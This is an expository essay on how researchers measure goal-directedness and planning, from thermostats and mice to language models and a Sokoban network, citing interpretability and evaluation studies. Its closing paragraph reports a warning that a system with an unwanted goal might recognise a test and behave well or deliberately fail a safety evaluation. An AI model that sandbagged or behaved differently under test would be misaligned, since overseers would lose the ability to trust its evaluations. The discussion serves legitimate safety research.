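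Ashby's ultrastable thermostat, which switches to a new gain and reference when the room gets too hot or too cold, seems to pass the test without its designer's help. Suppose its heater now cools, and is holding a room at 20 degrees on a day hot enough to bring it to 30. The first entry on the thermostat's list, with a reference of 40, would soon take the room below 15. The thermostat would then switch to the second entry, with a gain of −1 and a reference of 20. That gain, which made the feedback positive when the heater warmed the room, now makes it negative. Because this thermostat uses integral control, which leaves no error in steady weather, the room gradually returns to 20. A language model might pass too, if a written warning that "left" now means "right" is enough to change what it does.

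An ordinary thermostat fails Kenton's test, even though it corrects the temperature when someone opens a window. Opening a window disturbs the room but leaves the heater's effect on it unchanged, while reversing the heater changes what the thermostat's own actions do. A system can cope with the first kind of change and not the second. The test is mostly informative about how the thermostat came to have a feedback loop that corrects in the right direction.

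### How well a goal predicts

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that Kenton's method depends on which variables someone has labelled as mechanisms. Without those labels, it finds no agent in a nearly identical mouse example. The method also gives only a yes-or-no answer. They want to know how goal-directed a system is, so they return to Dennett and measure how well a goal predicts its behaviour.

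To do this, they imagine an agent that has the goal but is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, it chooses action d in situation s with a probability proportional to exp(βU), where U is the value of that action for the goal. The number β represents competence. At zero the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. With n possible actions, the score is

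MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [log p(d | s) − log(1/n)]

Here p is the probability that the imagined agent assigns to what the real system did. The score measures how much better the goal predicts the system's choices than random guessing. A mouse that heads towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

To apply this to a thermostat set to 20 degrees, suppose an experimenter brings the room to 17 or 23 degrees equally often and records whether the heater comes on. An action counts as good for the goal "near 20" if it moves the room towards 20.

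| What the heater does | Score for "near 20" | Score for "as hot as possible" |
|---|---|---|
| Always on at 17, always off at 23 | 0.69 | 0 |
| The same, but wrong one time in twenty | 0.49 | 0 |
| Jammed on | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always off at 17, always on at 23 | 0.69 | 0 |

The last row is a thermostat wired backwards. It scores as well as a working one because anyone who knows that it always does the wrong thing can predict it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues point out that giving such cases a negative score would fix this. The jammed heater is a worse problem. It gets the maximum score for the goal of keeping the room hot, much as the rock seemed to have the goal of keeping the pipe dry, but the heater would fail Kenton's test at once.

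The measure does rule out some false goals, because a system always scores zero for anything it cannot influence. The heater runs on cold days, but it cannot change the weather, so it scores zero for the goal of cold weather.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's choices can affect next week only through the state of things tomorrow, the system scores at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week. A woman who stacks logs tonight so that she will be warm on Friday acts just like someone who wants a full log store tomorrow. An observer therefore doesn't have to wait until Friday for evidence that she is pursuing a goal, but can't tell from the logs alone which of the two goals it is.

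### A rhyme chosen in advance

Researchers can also look inside a trained network for a present state that represents a future result. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, did this with rhyming couplets. A language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time. After a first line ending with "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had guessed that the model wrote without much forethought until it neared the end of the line.

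The researchers found that features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the network that tends to occur with a particular idea. These features also influenced the words before the rhyme, such as "like", which sets up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed the features, the model ended the line with "habit", which also rhymes, and changed the words before it to fit.

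In a further test on 25 poems, researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the planning stage. The model ended its line with the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases, often by writing a different sentence. After a first line about moonlight, for instance, it replaced a line ending in "night" with one about a meadow's "verdant green".

By the interventionist test, the state at the line break is a cause of the words that follow. It resembles a reference signal, since changing it changes how the line ends. To find out whether the model also corrects for disturbances, one could force an awkward word into the middle of the line and see whether the line still ends with "rabbit".

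Later studies suggest that such planning is widespread but varies between models. *What's the plan?* (2026) examined 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It found that adding a suitable pattern of activity could change both the rhyme and the answers to questions. A model about to answer "elephant", for example, has to write "an" first.

Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, studied three families of models and found information about the coming rhyme in the network's activity at the end of the first line, with a stronger signal in larger models. But when they replaced that activity with activity from another case, only one model, Gemma-3-27B, depended on it. The two results may be compatible, because pushing a network hard enough to change its rhyme shows that it can use such a signal, but it may not normally rely on one in that place.

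### Boxes on a grid

The clearest evidence that a network uses a plan comes from a much smaller system. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull the boxes, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The network is "model-free", meaning its builders gave it no separate model of the game to plan with.

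Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the direction from which the player would next enter each square of the board and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. An observer can be sure of these directions only after the game, but the probes could predict both far better from the network's activity than from the board itself. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

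The network's planned routes seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. Some led to a dead end and were replaced, so the network had represented pushes that never happened. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the network's plans became more accurate.

The researchers then changed the plans in 200 levels they had built, where the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long path and normally took the short one. During play, they added activity that meant "never" to the squares of the short path, and activity for the right direction to the start of the long one. The player then took the long path and solved the level in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which of the network's three layers they altered. With activity from untrained probes, it did so in only about 30 per cent. In similar levels with two routes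 for a box, the method worked in 56 to 81 per cent of cases.

Bush and colleagues also found that during training the network began to benefit from extra computing time only once these representations had formed. This makes it unlikely that the probes had detected a by-product. The player's next step depends on a representation of later steps, much as the forecasting heater's output at three o'clock depended on its forecast for six.

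### Slacking and distraction

Having a plan is different from pursuing a goal with full effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result the system's abilities allow − random result)

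A thermostat that runs a feeble heater flat out in freezing weather would score 1, even if the room never got above 16 degrees.

In one of the tasks Everitt and colleagues used, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, with a random error each time. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately the model estimated a block's height when that was its only task, then calculated how tall its towers should be if it measured that accurately while building. If random towers average 15 centimetres, the model's skill would allow 17, and its towers average 16, its score is 0.5 because 16 is halfway between 15 and 17.

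In a spring 2025 test of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Models did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer did not matter.

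The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable. But the score depends on the assumption that a model uses more of its ability on a short task than on a long one. If a model underperforms equally on both, its measured ability will be too low and its score too high.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with an examination of the network's internal representations. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, to find its way to a goal square on grids of various sizes. It did worse on larger grids and on those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model was responding to the task itself.

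When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, so the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. Because keys usually help players progress in games, Arghal and colleagues suspect that an association from training was competing with the goal in the instructions.

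They also trained probes to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid, which was blurred. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. These moves are poor evidence that the model lacked the goal, just as a cold room is poor evidence that a thermostat has no setting when a lamp is warming its sensor.

The evidence that the model uses these pictures and plans is weaker than in the Sokoban study. Replacing activity in a single layer at the positions where the probes worked had no effect on its moves. The moves changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once, at other positions in the text.

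### More goals than evidence

Any behaviour fits the goal of behaving in exactly that way. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic system gets the maximum score for some goal about its own actions, so they advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness by the text it produces. They prefer goals about the state of the world, though researchers must still choose which of those goals to use.

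In one experiment, a simulated agent followed the best behaviour for reaching any square in a goal region at the edge of a grid. As the region grew from one square to three, the score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed at about 34, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if only those squares were its goal.

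*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) holds that a given system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and doubts that agents can be separated from non-agents in principle. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, set out conditions for testing a particular interpretation. The system's internal states must work as beliefs that change by Bayes' rule, and its actions must be the best ones given those beliefs and the goal. But a system that meets these conditions for one goal may also meet them for another. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that behavioural measures also have problems when goals are coarse or several agents interact.

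Part of a language model's goal usually comes from outside, in the prompt, which works rather like a thermostat's dial. If a householder turns the dial to a different number every hour, a record of room temperatures will look aimless to anyone who doesn't also have a record of the dial settings. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that the goal of a system that takes instructions has to be defined partly in terms of the instruction. In the thermostat example, the goal of keeping the room near the current dial setting would fit the temperature record very well.

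Everitt and colleagues measured only how well models pursued the goal in the prompt. They note that training may also have given the models goals of their own, such as keeping answers short, which would conflict with measuring a block twenty times. A low score could therefore mean that a model is weakly goal-directed, or that it is pursuing a different goal. The useless key seems to be a small example of a model pursuing a different goal.

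A goal is hardest to identify when nothing has ever disturbed it. If it is always 10 degrees outside, a timer that runs the heater enough to add nine degrees keeps the room at 19, just as a thermostat does. The heater's output is the same in both cases, so no record from the room could show which device is controlling it. Telling them apart requires a disturbance, such as opening a window, as in the test for the controlled variable. The thermostat would then increase the heater's output to bring the room back to 19, while the timer would leave it unchanged.

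The same problem arises with the mouse if the cheese has always been on the right, because the mouse may be seeking either the cheese or just the right-hand square. An experimenter can move the cheese to the left and give the mouse time to learn, as in Kenton's experiments. If the mouse starts going left, its learning process was responding to the cheese. But to find out what the mouse's present policy is directed at, she has to watch its first trip after the move, when it can see or smell the cheese but has not yet learned anything new. If it runs to the empty square on the right, years of finding cheese there have taught it to go right rather than to seek cheese.

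For a trained network, the same test means changing the situation without retraining. This works less well if the network can recognise a test. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with an unwanted goal might behave well, or deliberately fail a safety evaluation, when that serves its goal. A tester would need to find and change the system's internal representation of that goal, as Bush and colleagues did with the route to the boxes.
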